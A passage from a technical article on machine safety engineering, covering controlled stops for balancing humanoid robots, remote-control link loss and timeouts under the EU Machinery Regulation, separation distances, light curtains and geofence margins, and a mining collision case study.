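This is the energy of a 10 kg casting that has fallen about 7 metres. If the robot topples like a uniform pole of length L = 1.8 metres, its head reaches the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second. A person underneath would not absorb all of the energy, because the robot's structure and the floor would take some of it, but the head's speed is nearly 30 times the limit of 0.25 metres per second used for the arm near people in the earlier example.

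The fall also develops quickly. For small angles, the lean of such a pole grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(2L/3g) ≈ 0.35 s

If a balance controller pauses, a 1° lean grows to about 9° after one second and more than 30° after 1.5 seconds. The controller may therefore be unable to recover after even a one-second pause.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. He wants safety systems to use more information about the robot and its surroundings so that they can slow, reroute or pause it before a full stop is necessary. His company sells safety controllers and software for this purpose. The proposal makes sense for a robot that may fall whenever it stops, but the added sensors and software can give wrong results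 or fail, so the robot still needs a last resort.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), gives the most detailed analysis of the problem. It is an expert review of the standards and contains no new stopping experiments. The group concludes that locking the joints and switching off the power, the conventional safe state for an arm, is not necessarily safe for a humanoid, and that designers must assume that a locked pose is unstable. Nearly all existing safety standards for specific kinds of robot assume a fixed or statically stable base. The one exception the group found, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, does not exclude legs, but its stability tests consider only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base.

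### When the stop depends on balance

The obvious solution is a category 1 stop, in which the robot halts, then kneels or sits down before it loses power. But the joint sensors, computer, drives, battery and balance controller must all keep working until the robot is down, so balancing becomes part of the safety system, as Prather and Keller put it.

Many legged robots balance using a policy trained in simulation. Such a robot needs the policy in order to stop, so the policy must have a Performance Level, which the bin-picking policy did not need. A fixed envelope can still limit how fast the robot walks and how hard it pushes, but nothing outside the policy guarantees that the robot will reach a safe state.

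Performance Levels are also hard to apply to balance. ISO 10218 typically requires PL d for the high-risk safety functions of industrial robots. Suppose a humanoid receives one stop command an hour and falls in one of every thousand stops. If each fall counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. To show with 95% confidence that the robot falls in fewer than one stop in a million, engineers would need about three million test stops without a fall. The result would hold only for the floors, loads and gaits in the test.

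The study group objects to using failures per hour as the measure, because it suits parts such as relays and processors, which wear out or break at a roughly steady rate. Whether a robot keeps its balance depends on its posture, its load, the floor and any push it receives, and it can fall when every component is working as designed. Carmakers face a similar problem with automated driving, and they use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault. The group recommends a similar analysis for humanoids. It also reports that no standard test methods exist for balance as a safety function, so a manufacturer has to develop its own evidence.

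A designer can make the stop less dependent on the learned policy, for example by adding a fallback controller, a simpler, verified program that only lowers the robot to the ground. This program is easier to check than a policy that can walk, climb and carry, but it has to take over from whatever posture the robot is in, perhaps mid-stride on a ramp with a full crate. As on the arm, a timer can cut the power if the robot has not reached the ground in time, but here that may cause the fall the stop was meant to avoid.

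Other measures are meant to limit the harm when a robot falls. The study group suggests soft contact surfaces, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. It also discusses robots that keep both feet on the ground when someone approaches and position themselves so that they would fall away from the person. The passive measures are easier to defend because they do not depend on the controller, whereas falling in a chosen direction requires good information about where people are. Some makers avoid legs. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which lowers the centre of mass and makes a conventional stop much safer.

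### The missing standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, on wheels or in some other way. According to ISO's proposal for the project, the new standard is needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

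The text is a committee draft that ISO has sent to the members of its robotics committee for consultation, with a wider vote to follow. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish by mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover how a household robot should stop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part, on integrating these robots into complete applications, has not yet been developed.

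In Europe this leaves a gap of well over a year. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require legged robots, like all other machines, to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. DIN lists a parallel European version of the standard, which could eventually give manufacturers a presumption of conformity. Until then, they have to show by other means that their robots meet the requirement.

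### How makers bring a robot down

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves containers in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, early versions had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with that controller failed. This account is more credible than most company statements because Agility is reporting that its own safety measure created a new hazard.

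Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication is lost. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions are rated PL d. When somebody presses the button, the motors stay powered until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The PL d rating means that the controller will reliably command the stop, but it does not show how often Digit stays upright while stopping. Agility did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, and its deployed robots work behind physical barriers.

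Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company wants to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026. The robot weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, AI software and several sensors look for people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot avoid them, stop or sit down. Sitting reduces the energy released if the robot later loses power and falls. A drop of 0.9 metres would release about 1,140 joules, compared with about 380 joules if sitting leaves only 0.3 metres to fall.

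So far the evidence for Digit 5 consists of company statements and a promotional video described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer says the company is still building its safety case, and the first customers are due to receive the robot in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA, which supplies the computing platform, reports that the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland is inspecting it for certification readiness. That inspection precedes certification and covers the computer, not the robot's ability to sit down safely. Because AI detects the people, it is also part of the safety function.

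Neura Robotics, a German company, uses a different last resort for its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. According to an article in Mint, its founder, David Reger, said the robot tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. A vertical collapse releases as much energy as a sideways fall through the same height, but it keeps most of the impact within the robot's footprint. It could still crush a foot or trap a child standing against the robot. This is a design claim, and a buyer would need to know how often the collapse stays vertical when the robot is walking, turning or carrying a load.

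## Remote operation and the loss of a link

Buttons and sensors on or near the machine trigger the stop functions described so far. A remote operator depends on a radio or network link, which can fail while the machine is moving. The machine's required response to a lost link depends on how much its safety relied on the operator.

For example, a worker might use a radio transmitter to drive a truck that carries bins of castings to the bin-picking arm. The truck could also drive itself while a supervisor in a control room receives its alerts, or the factory's scheduling software could send it a task, such as fetching a bin, and let it choose its route and speed. A remote driver watches for people in the way, so losing the link removes that protection. In the other two cases, the truck must already be able to protect people without help.

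The EU Machinery Regulation defines the first two roles. A driver is an operator responsible for the machine's movement, who may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A supervisor is responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The Regulation has no term for someone who only sends tasks. If it creates no hazard, a machine in automatic mode may start without human intervention, so a message from the scheduling software can then set the truck in motion.

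### One point of control

If two people could move the same truck, one might start it while the other was reaching underneath. Section 1.2.2 of Annex III therefore requires that using one control position lock out all the others, except for their stop controls. Part 1 of the robot standard ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics*, lists "single-point-of-control" among its safety functions, so the lockout has to be as dependable as other protective measures. IDEC, which makes industrial switches, reports in *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) that ISO added a clause to Part 2 on local control, remote control and single point of control.

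The 2011 edition of Part 1 already gave priority to local control. Once a technician had put the robot under the control of a hand-held pendant, no other source could start it or switch it back to remote control. This protects the person closest to the arm, who is most likely to be hurt, but only if the technician selects local control before going in. Anyone who enters without doing so relies on the guards and scanners.

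A radio-controlled machine must also distinguish the messages meant for it from others. IEC 62745, the standard for wireless control stations, requires measures such as an address code in each message, so that a command affects only the intended machine (IEC, 2017). Section 3.3 of Annex III requires each remote control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls, and the machine to respond only to the intended units. Otherwise, a driver who picked up the wrong transmitter could move a truck on the other side of a wall. An address code prevents such mix-ups, but an attacker can copy it.

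### Controls that someone has to hold

A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while the operator keeps pressing it. Section 3.3.1 requires most driving controls that can cause dangerous movements to return to neutral on release. A machine whose driver walks beside it may travel only while the driver keeps operating the control. Dangerous functions that a technician has to run with a guard open must also run only while the control is held.

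An enabling device permits movement but does not start it, which takes a command from another control. It usually has three positions, and only the middle one permits movement, so the machine stops if a startled person lets go or clenches their hand. ISO lists the enabling function as a safety function too.

A technician can also use an enabling device with a learned controller, for example while standing beside the arm as a new policy makes its first picks. Releasing the device stops the arm whatever the policy commands. The technician's reaction time limits this protection. The device also detects only whether a hand is holding it correctly, so the arm can keep moving while the technician looks elsewhere.

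A member of the team that maintains IEC 60204-1 writes in Hoist Magazine that wireless stations must also have a separate and clearly identifiable means of stopping the machine. An emergency stop must be available at all times, and no wireless button can guarantee this because its battery may be flat or the transmitter out of range. In a draft second edition of IEC 62745, IEC (2025) therefore notes that a wireless emergency stop must not be the machine's only one. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026.

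### Four reasons to stop

Section 3.3.3 of Annex III requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately, and to prevent potentially dangerous operation, in four situations:

- The driver loses control.
- The machine receives a stop signal.
- The machine detects a fault in a safety-related part of the system.
- The machine detects no validation signal within a specified time.

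The 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1 has a similar list for wireless control, quoted in another Hoist Magazine article. The list includes the stop signal, the fault and the missing signal, but not the driver's loss of control. A driver can lose control while the link still works, for example by fainting or dropping the transmitter. The machine can detect this only through indirect signs, such as a released lever or a transmitter lying on its side.

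The last condition is needed because a stop signal cannot arrive over a lost link. IEC calls a stop that the transmitter commands an active stop, and one caused by the absence of a valid signal a passive stop. While the driver is not touching the levers, the transmitter can send neutral messages, which keep the link valid without moving anything. So the truck can stand ready for minutes at a time, but it will stop if the battery fails or it drives out of range.

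The return of the link can also be dangerous. If the driver is still pushing the lever forward when the signal comes back, the truck could lurch forward. IEC therefore requires the receiver to ignore dangerous commands until it has received a neutral message, so the driver has to release the lever and push it again. More generally, section 1.2.6 of Annex III requires that neither the interruption of a network connection nor its return create a hazard. The corresponding section of the 2006 directive covered only the power supply.

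Interference can also corrupt a message without breaking the link. Each message carries an error-detection code, but a few corrupted messages will pass the check by chance. For safety functions, IEC limits the rate of such undetected errors to 1% of the function's permitted rate of dangerous failures. The rate is

Λ = R × ν × b

where R is the probability that an erroneous message passes undetected, ν is the number of safety-related messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. Suppose a transmitter sends 20 messages a second to one truck, or 72,000 an hour. One way to meet IEC's basic requirement for all messages is to keep R below 10⁻⁸, on the assumption that interference flips one bit in a thousand. At that value, Λ would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one undetected error in about 58 days. If the stop function may fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the upper limit for PL d,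 Λ must stay below 10⁻⁸ and R below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A link that is good enough for ordinary commands can therefore be far too weak for a safety function.

The draft second edition would require an automatic stop. It would also require each safety function of the wireless system to reach at least PL c with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the function, or an equivalent SIL 1 design. IEC can still change the text, and European publication is planned for June 2027.

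### Choosing the timeout

The Regulation lets the manufacturer set the "specified time". Hoist Magazine gives about 500 milliseconds as typical for radio controls. In a brochure on wireless machine controls, the Dutch industry association FME (2024) treats 500 milliseconds as the maximum and requires a risk analysis to justify any period without a connection.

Suppose the truck travels at v = 2 metres per second, has a timeout of T = 0.5 seconds and brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared. After the last valid signal it travels

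s = vT + v²/(2a) = 1 m + 1 m = 2 m

The machine covers half of this distance while waiting for the timeout and half while braking. A shorter timeout reduces only the first half, and it causes more needless stops. Suppose the transmitter sends a message every 50 milliseconds and random interference destroys 1% of the messages. Suppose also that steel shelving blocks the signal for 0.3 seconds ten times an hour and for one second once an hour. The driver remains at the levers throughout, so any stop these losses cause is needless.

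| Timeout | Distance after the last signal | Needless stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 m | about 18 |
| 0.25 s | 1.5 m | about 11 |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m | about 1 |
| 2 s | 5.0 m | 0 |

With a timeout of 0.1 seconds, two lost messages in a row stop the truck, and this happens by chance about seven times an hour even without the shelving. With a timeout of 0.25 seconds or more, nearly all the stops come from the shelving rather than from random losses. In this example, 0.5 seconds is a good compromise because it is longer than the short interruptions. At another site, the manufacturer would have to measure how long the interruptions last, since an average loss rate does not show whether losses come singly or in bursts.

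Needless stops also affect safety because they can shift a load, wear out the brakes and tempt people to disable the function. A long timeout is harder to justify, since the truck keeps following the last command while nobody can correct it. Reducing the speed often works better than adjusting the timeout. At 1 metre per second with the same 0.5-second timeout, the truck travels only 0.75 metres before it stops.

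All of this assumes that a stationary machine is safe. For a walking robot such as Digit, the passive stop has to start a controlled descent.

### What a supervisor may order

Under section 3.2.4, a supervisor has much less authority than a driver and may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, for example when a truck has stopped in front of a fire exit. The supervisor may not steer the truck around a fallen pallet or raise its speed. Someone who needs to steer it must take over as driver, and the four stop conditions and the requirement for an adequate view from the driving position then apply. A company that sells "remote assistance" with a joystick is therefore offering remote driving.

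The Regulation also allows the supervisor to give these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must provide a complete and accurate view of its operation and warn of dangerous situations that require intervention.

Read literally, the visibility condition applies to stopping as well as starting. If a camera failed, the supervisory function would have to block the supervisor's stop command just when stopping made most sense. This can hardly be the intention, since section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts. A sensible design blocks commands to start or move the truck when the view is lost, and either keeps the stop command available or stops the truck automatically.

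Under section 3.3, the truck's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action. If the supervisor presses start while someone is standing in front of the truck, the scanner must still keep it from moving. The truck must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it.

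The Regulation is less clear about a lost link to the supervisor. It defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch all the time, but it forbids the machine from operating when the supervisory function is not active. Read strictly, this means the truck must stop when the link breaks, though a looser reading counts the function as active as long as the truck is ready to reconnect. The strict reading is more convincing for long interruptions, because a supervisor who looks away can still receive an alert, but not over a broken link. The truck's own scanner protects people while the link is down, so the timeout before the truck stops can reasonably be much longer than the half second allowed for a driver.

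Tasks depend even less on the link, because once the truck has its order, it can finish the trip without further messages from the scheduling software, provided that any supervisory function it needs remains active. The restrictions in section 3.2.4 apply to the supervisory function, so they do not seem to prohibit a separate channel for tasks. A manufacturer that puts supervision and tasks on the same screen should keep the two functions technically separate. Otherwise, the supervisor could use a new task to give orders that the section does not allow.

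### Software in the operator's place

Suppose the factory connects a language model to the truck's remote controls. The model receives camera images and a written instruction, and sends the commands that used to come from the levers. Operators and supervisors are persons under the Regulation, so the model cannot legally be the driver or the supervisor. IEC 62745 does not fit either, because it covers commands from control stations that people operate by hand, and its draft second edition requires at least one stop that starts with a deliberate human action.

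Hold-to-run controls lose their purpose when a program operates them. A worker who faints lets go of the lever, but a program can transmit the "lever held" signal indefinitely. The validation signal also becomes weaker evidence, because it shows only that some program is still transmitting. If that program runs separately from the model, the signal continues after the model has crashed. A designer can fix this by labeling each command with the time of the camera image it was based on and having the truck reject commands based on images that are too old.

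Old images are a problem even when the system is working normally. If the model needs two seconds to turn an image into a command, a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres before it responds to what the image showed. This delay makes such a model better suited to sending the truck tasks than to steering it.

A recent, correctly addressed command can still be wrong. Hoist Magazine, drawing on the radio-control maker Autec, describes this problem in transmitters. Two decoders in the receiver can compare results and stop the machine if they disagree, but if a transmitter fault puts the wrong command in a well-formed message, both will accept it. The remedy for transmitters is to duplicate the electronics that encode the command. Duplicating a learned model would not give the same protection, because both copies would make the same mistakes.

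The duties that concern the machine itself apply whether a person or a model sends the commands. The truck must stay within the limits of its safety functions, respond only to the intended control units, and remain safe when the network fails. The requirement for a single point of control also applies to software, so a technician who selects local control must be able to lock out the model as reliably as they can lock out a colleague in the control room.

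The driver's duty to watch for people is the hardest to transfer to the model. Section 1.2.2 requires the operator to be able to check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone before starting the machine. If the operator can't do this, the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If that isn't possible either, it must give a warning and enough time to leave. A human driver also keeps watching for people once the truck is moving. If the model takes over, the truck needs to qualify as autonomous mobile machinery, which must either detect people itself or work in an enclosed zone. A factory that only replaces the driver with the model loses the protection the driver provided, and adding a scanner to restore it may count as a substantial modification.

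A model with several cameras may detect people more reliably than a tired driver looking at a small screen, which is a good reason to let the model slow the truck early. But if the safety of people near the truck depends on the model detecting them, the model performs a safety function and has to meet the stricter requirements for one. If a conventional scanner stops the truck in time, their safety doesn't depend on the model, and the model doesn't have to meet those requirements.

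## Separation distances, protected zones and geofences

Limits on position differ in what they measure and therefore in what they can prevent. For example, a scanner can stop a driverless truck before it hits someone, but it cannot keep the truck inside the factory. Joint limits, workspace limits and geofences (boundaries defined by coordinates) depend only on where the machine is. With a guarded zone, the system usually detects only that somebody has entered. A separation distance depends on the positions of both the machine and the person.

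| Limit | Measurement | Usual sensor | Usual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or workspace limit | Joint angles, and the tool position calculated from them | Encoders in the joints | PL d |
| Separation distance | Distance to the nearest person | Safety laser scanner | PL d |
| Guarded zone | An open door or an interrupted light beam | Interlock switch or light curtain | PL d or PL e |
| Geofence | Coordinates of the machine | Satellite receiver | None by itself |

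These grades apply to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. A PL d scanner provides a PL d function only if the safety controller and the drives also reach that level.

### Limits on joints and workspace

An encoder in each joint of the bin-picking arm measures the joint's angle. The safety controller calculates the tool's position from these angles and the lengths of the arm's segments, then compares it with stored boundaries, such as a vertical plane beside a walkway. The arm in the earlier example needed 14.5 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second, so the controller has to trigger the stop while the tool is still at least that far from the walkway.

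The calculation depends on an accurate description of the tool. If the integrator enters a 25-centimetre gripper as 15 centimetres, the fingertips can pass the plane by 10 centimetres without either channel of the monitor detecting it. A casting that sticks out of the gripper causes the same error. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* has a separate clause on setting the tool centre point, the reference point that represents the tool in such calculations.

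*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The old edition set PL d as the general requirement for all robots. The new one keeps PL d for Class II robots but accepts PL b for Class I robots. Class I robots have moving parts that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. PL b permits up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the limit for PL d. This is reasonable for a small, slow arm that can do little harm by itself, but one fitted with a blade may need more reliable limits than PL b provides.

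The new edition also covers dynamic limits, which change during operation. For example, the arm may have to stay in the right half of its cell while a worker refills the bin on the left. The permitted areas and the rule for switching between them stay fixed. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard now includes ways to verify stored safety settings, such as checksums. A checksum can detect that a limit has been changed, but not that the original limit was wrong.

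### The distance kept from people

Where people and the arm share a space, a fixed boundary may be too restrictive, and the arm can instead keep its distance from whoever is there. ISO/TS 15066, in a copy on the website of Certifico, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The distance must be long enough for the arm to stop before the two can meet:

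S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C is the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

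Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With 0.1 metres each for intrusion and uncertainty, the distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.09 m

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this distance. If the sensor takes another 0.2 seconds, for example because a computer has to process a camera image, both the person and the arm keep moving during the delay. This adds 0.52 metres and raises the distance to 1.61 metres.

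If the arm slows to 0.5 metres per second with the same braking, it stops in 0.15 seconds over less than 4 centimetres, and the required distance falls to 0.69 metres. The manufacturer therefore needs reliable stopping figures. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218 now requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach for robots that have no safety function to limit their stopping time or distance.

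*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The arm stops when someone enters the protective field. Between the inner boundary d₀ and the outer boundary d₁, its speed rises with the person's distance d:

v = v_nom × (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

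where v_nom is the normal speed. With d₀ at 1.09 metres and d₁ at 2.09 metres, the arm runs at half speed when someone is 1.59 metres away. At that speed it needs only 0.69 metres, so this simple rule leaves a large reserve.

The same paper proposes using cameras to record where workers spend their time and then calculating a better layout for the fields. This could shorten cycle times, but someone may later stand where nobody stood during the recording. A person should therefore check the proposed layout against the distance formula before installing it. If the system applied its own proposals automatically, it would be changing the envelope based on data.

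The assumed speed of the person must also be chosen carefully. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. That is a plausible walking speed in such a space, but people can reach much faster. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, uses 2 metres per second for hands and arms, which would add about 28 centimetres to the separation distance given the experiment's reaction and stopping times. The experiment also recorded how long the arm stayed closer than the calculated distance, whereas a safety function would have to stop the arm.

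In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers on a working production line without a fence. They all work for Neuromeka, the Korean robot maker whose factory hosted the trial. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables in electric motors while workers came by to load parts and collect finished products. A neural network used three-dimensional laser scans to predict where objects were around the robot. The robot slowed when an object was in an outer zone and made a protective stop when one was in an inner zone.

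The robot finished 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, some 24 minutes longer than the same number of uninterrupted cycles would have taken, so the zones reduced output only slightly in this trial. But unlike the policies that handled the cables, the network performed a safety function, because it determined whether anything was in a zone. Five hours of operation cannot show that such a function meets PL d.

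### Guarded zones

A guarded zone needs a simpler measurement, since the sensor only has to detect that someone has opened a door or crossed a line. The line must still be far enough from the hazard for the machine to stop in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the ISO 13855 formula for a light curtain:

S = K × T + C, with C = 8(d − 14)

K is the approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person. T is the total time from detection to standstill, and d is the diameter in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a curtain with d = 30 millimetres and an arm that comes to rest 0.4 seconds after detection, S is 768 millimetres. The formula leaves out the robot's travel because S is measured from the curtain to the hazard. The designer can treat the point nearest the curtain that the arm can reach as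 the hazard, but joint or workspace limits must then keep the arm from going past it.

This calculation is much less certain for a walking robot. According to the paper, the robot's stopping time depends on its balance policy and on where it is in its stride, and it may also walk towards the curtain. If a humanoid needs two seconds to come to a controlled stop, the formula gives 3.3 metres before adding the robot's own travel. The paper's method limits the robot's routes and speed and uses the longest stopping time measured. The paper presents the result as a worst-case bound, not a certified separation distance.

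A light curtain at the edge of a zone detects someone crossing it but not someone already inside. If a worker walks through and stands behind the bin, the beams are clear again. Therefore, either the arm must stay stopped until someone presses a reset button outside the zone, from a place where they can see that the zone is empty, or another sensor must monitor the floor inside.

### Machines that travel

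Section 3.3.3 of Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both. The regulation also requires the machinery's instructions to specify the intended travel area, the working areas and the danger zones.

A geofence alone meets neither condition. It keeps the machine in, but it does not keep people out or detect them.

Detection works well for a slow machine. A truck that travels at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 0.35 metres. At 10 metres per second, the same truck would need 26 metres, while the protective fields of safety laser scanners usually extend less than 10 metres. A fast machine therefore needs an enclosed zone, or a longer-range sensor that is harder to certify. Even a slow machine may need an enclosed zone as well as detection if people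 can step out in front of it from behind shelving.

The international standards for factory trucks, mining machines and farm machines strike this balance differently. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, assumes that the operator controls the building's layout. It generally requires PL d for the function that detects people. It also divides the floor into zones. Ordinary operating zones must have half a metre of free space on each side of the route so that people can step aside. Tighter places are hazard zones with additional restrictions. In an enclosed "confined zone", controlled access can replace some of the truck's own protection.

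ISO 17757, for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers the whole system around the machine, including positioning, digital maps, radio networks and control over who enters the autonomous area. It leaves the required reliability largely to the risk assessment. This approach suits trucks that weigh hundreds of tonnes and cannot stop within the range of a short-range scanner, but it also makes safety depend heavily on how the mine runs the site. The critical controls in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), an Australian fact sheet on collisions of autonomous equipment, have the same emphasis and include mine layout, separation of people from vehicles, and proximity detection.

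Farms are harder to control than factories or mines. Fields are often unfenced, public footpaths may cross them, and tall crops can hide a person from a sensor. The four-part 2024 edition of ISO 18497 addresses these problems with separate parts on obstacle protection and autonomous operating zones. The EU Machinery Regulation excludes tractors that fall under the separate tractor regulation, so a driverless tractor and a driverless weeding robot in the same field can come under different laws.

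### How much margin a geofence needs

A geofence is an obvious way to enforce the "defined task and movement space" that the Machinery Regulation requires for some machines, at least as far as the space is concerned. Since no machine can stop exactly on a line, the stop has to begin before the machine reaches it. For a machine with speed v, reaction time T, deceleration a and position error e, the margin is

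M = vT + v²/(2a) + e

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a position error of 3 metres, this gives

M = 5 + 25 + 3 = 33 m

In a field 100 metres wide, a 33-metre margin on both sides would leave a strip 34 metres wide where the machine could drive at full speed. Lowering the speed limit near the boundary avoids most of this loss. At 5 metres from the boundary, a machine with the same brakes may travel at 2 metres per second, because at that speed it needs 1 metre to react, 1 metre to brake and 3 metres for the position error.

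At high speed, most of the margin is braking distance, which depends on the ground. If rain halves the deceleration, the margin at 10 metres per second grows to 58 metres. The designer also has to measure the margin from the part of the machine that would cross the line first. A receiver on the roof may be several metres behind the front of a raised bucket, and the designer has to add that distance.

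### Accuracy and integrity

The 3 metres in this example must be an upper bound on the error, not a typical value. Manufacturers of satellite receivers usually state accuracy, which describes how close the reported position normally is to the true one. If a receiver is accurate to 3 metres 95% of the time, its error exceeds 3 metres for the other 5%, or 72 minutes in a day of continuous operation.

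Integrity is a measure of how much a user can trust the position, based on the probability that the error exceeds a stated limit without a timely warning. A receiver can be very accurate and still have poor integrity. For example, high-precision receivers count the wavelengths of the radio signal between satellite and antenna. If the count is wrong, the position may be off by decimetres or more while the receiver still reports an error of a few centimetres. Signals reflected from a building or the wall of a pit can also shift the position without any component failing.

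Integrity requirements are more detailed in aviation than in machinery. For some satellite-guided landing approaches, the probability of an unannounced excessive error must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the warning must arrive within 6 seconds. These figures don't transfer directly to machinery, because in 6 seconds the machine in the example would travel 60 metres, almost twice its margin.

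An ordinary satellite positioning receiver is not a safety-rated sensor by itself. Its maker does not normally specify a rate of dangerous failures, develop its software under a functional safety standard or guarantee a warning when the position is wrong. Installing two receivers helps if a circuit in one of them fails, but both use the same satellites and may receive the same reflected signals, and an attacker can falsify the signals to both.

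A designer can make a geofence stronger by comparing the satellite position with measurements from other sources, such as wheel rotation, inertial sensors or fixed landmarks, and stopping the machine when they disagree. The designer has to examine how each measurement fails. Wheel rotation, for example, is unreliable on mud because the wheels slip. If crossing the line could kill someone, as at the edge of a public road, a fence or ditch provides protection that does not depend on measuring position.

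### Commands that depend on location

A geofence can also restrict commands without restricting movement. A truck might be allowed to raise its forks above head height only in a loading bay, and a crop sprayer to open its nozzles only over the field. The safety controller compares the machine's position with a stored area and blocks the command outside that area, whether a driver or a policy issued it.

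The designer must also decide what happens if the machine loses track of its position or leaves the area during an action. Keeping the nozzles closed is usually safe, but a truck that has raised a load must still be able to lower it. A rule that blocks all fork commands outside the loading bay could leave the load in the air.

Other restrictions depend on where the operator stands. Section 1.2.2 of Annex III requires that, if necessary, a machine respond only to controls operated from predetermined zones or locations. A factory might require the driver of a radio-controlled truck to stand on a platform with a clear view of the loading bay. A control panel fixed inside the zone meets this requirement. A portable transmitter needs a way to establish its location, such as a short-range beacon on the platform. The strength of its ordinary radio signal is a poor guide because steel and concrete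 reflect and block radio waves.

Such a restriction should not apply to stop commands. A worker who sees a truck about to hit someone may be standing outside the control zone, and a needless stop is usually much less dangerous than an ignored stop command.

### Accidents inside the boundary

A geofence may not prevent a collision between machines that are already inside it. On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an occupied 120-tonne excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports that the mine had two geofences around the area. The outer one raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any semi-autonomous dozer from leaving. The excavator crossed neither because it was already working inside both.

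Within the area, the mine relied on a bank of earth, radio contact and eyesight to keep the machines apart. The bank was missing behind the strip where the dozer was working. Excavated material blocked the excavator operator's view, and he thought all the dozers had moved to the southern end. The dozers' remote supervisor was dealing with another machine. The excavator did not appear on the control system because a damaged sensor had disabled one of its position systems and the mine had never fitted the other.

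The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving towards its programmed coordinates. It stopped only when the control system detected that its tracks were slipping, about 14 seconds after first contact. The excavator operator was unhurt. An earlier risk assessment had identified collision avoidance equipment as a possible safeguard, but the mine had not considered it reasonably practicable.

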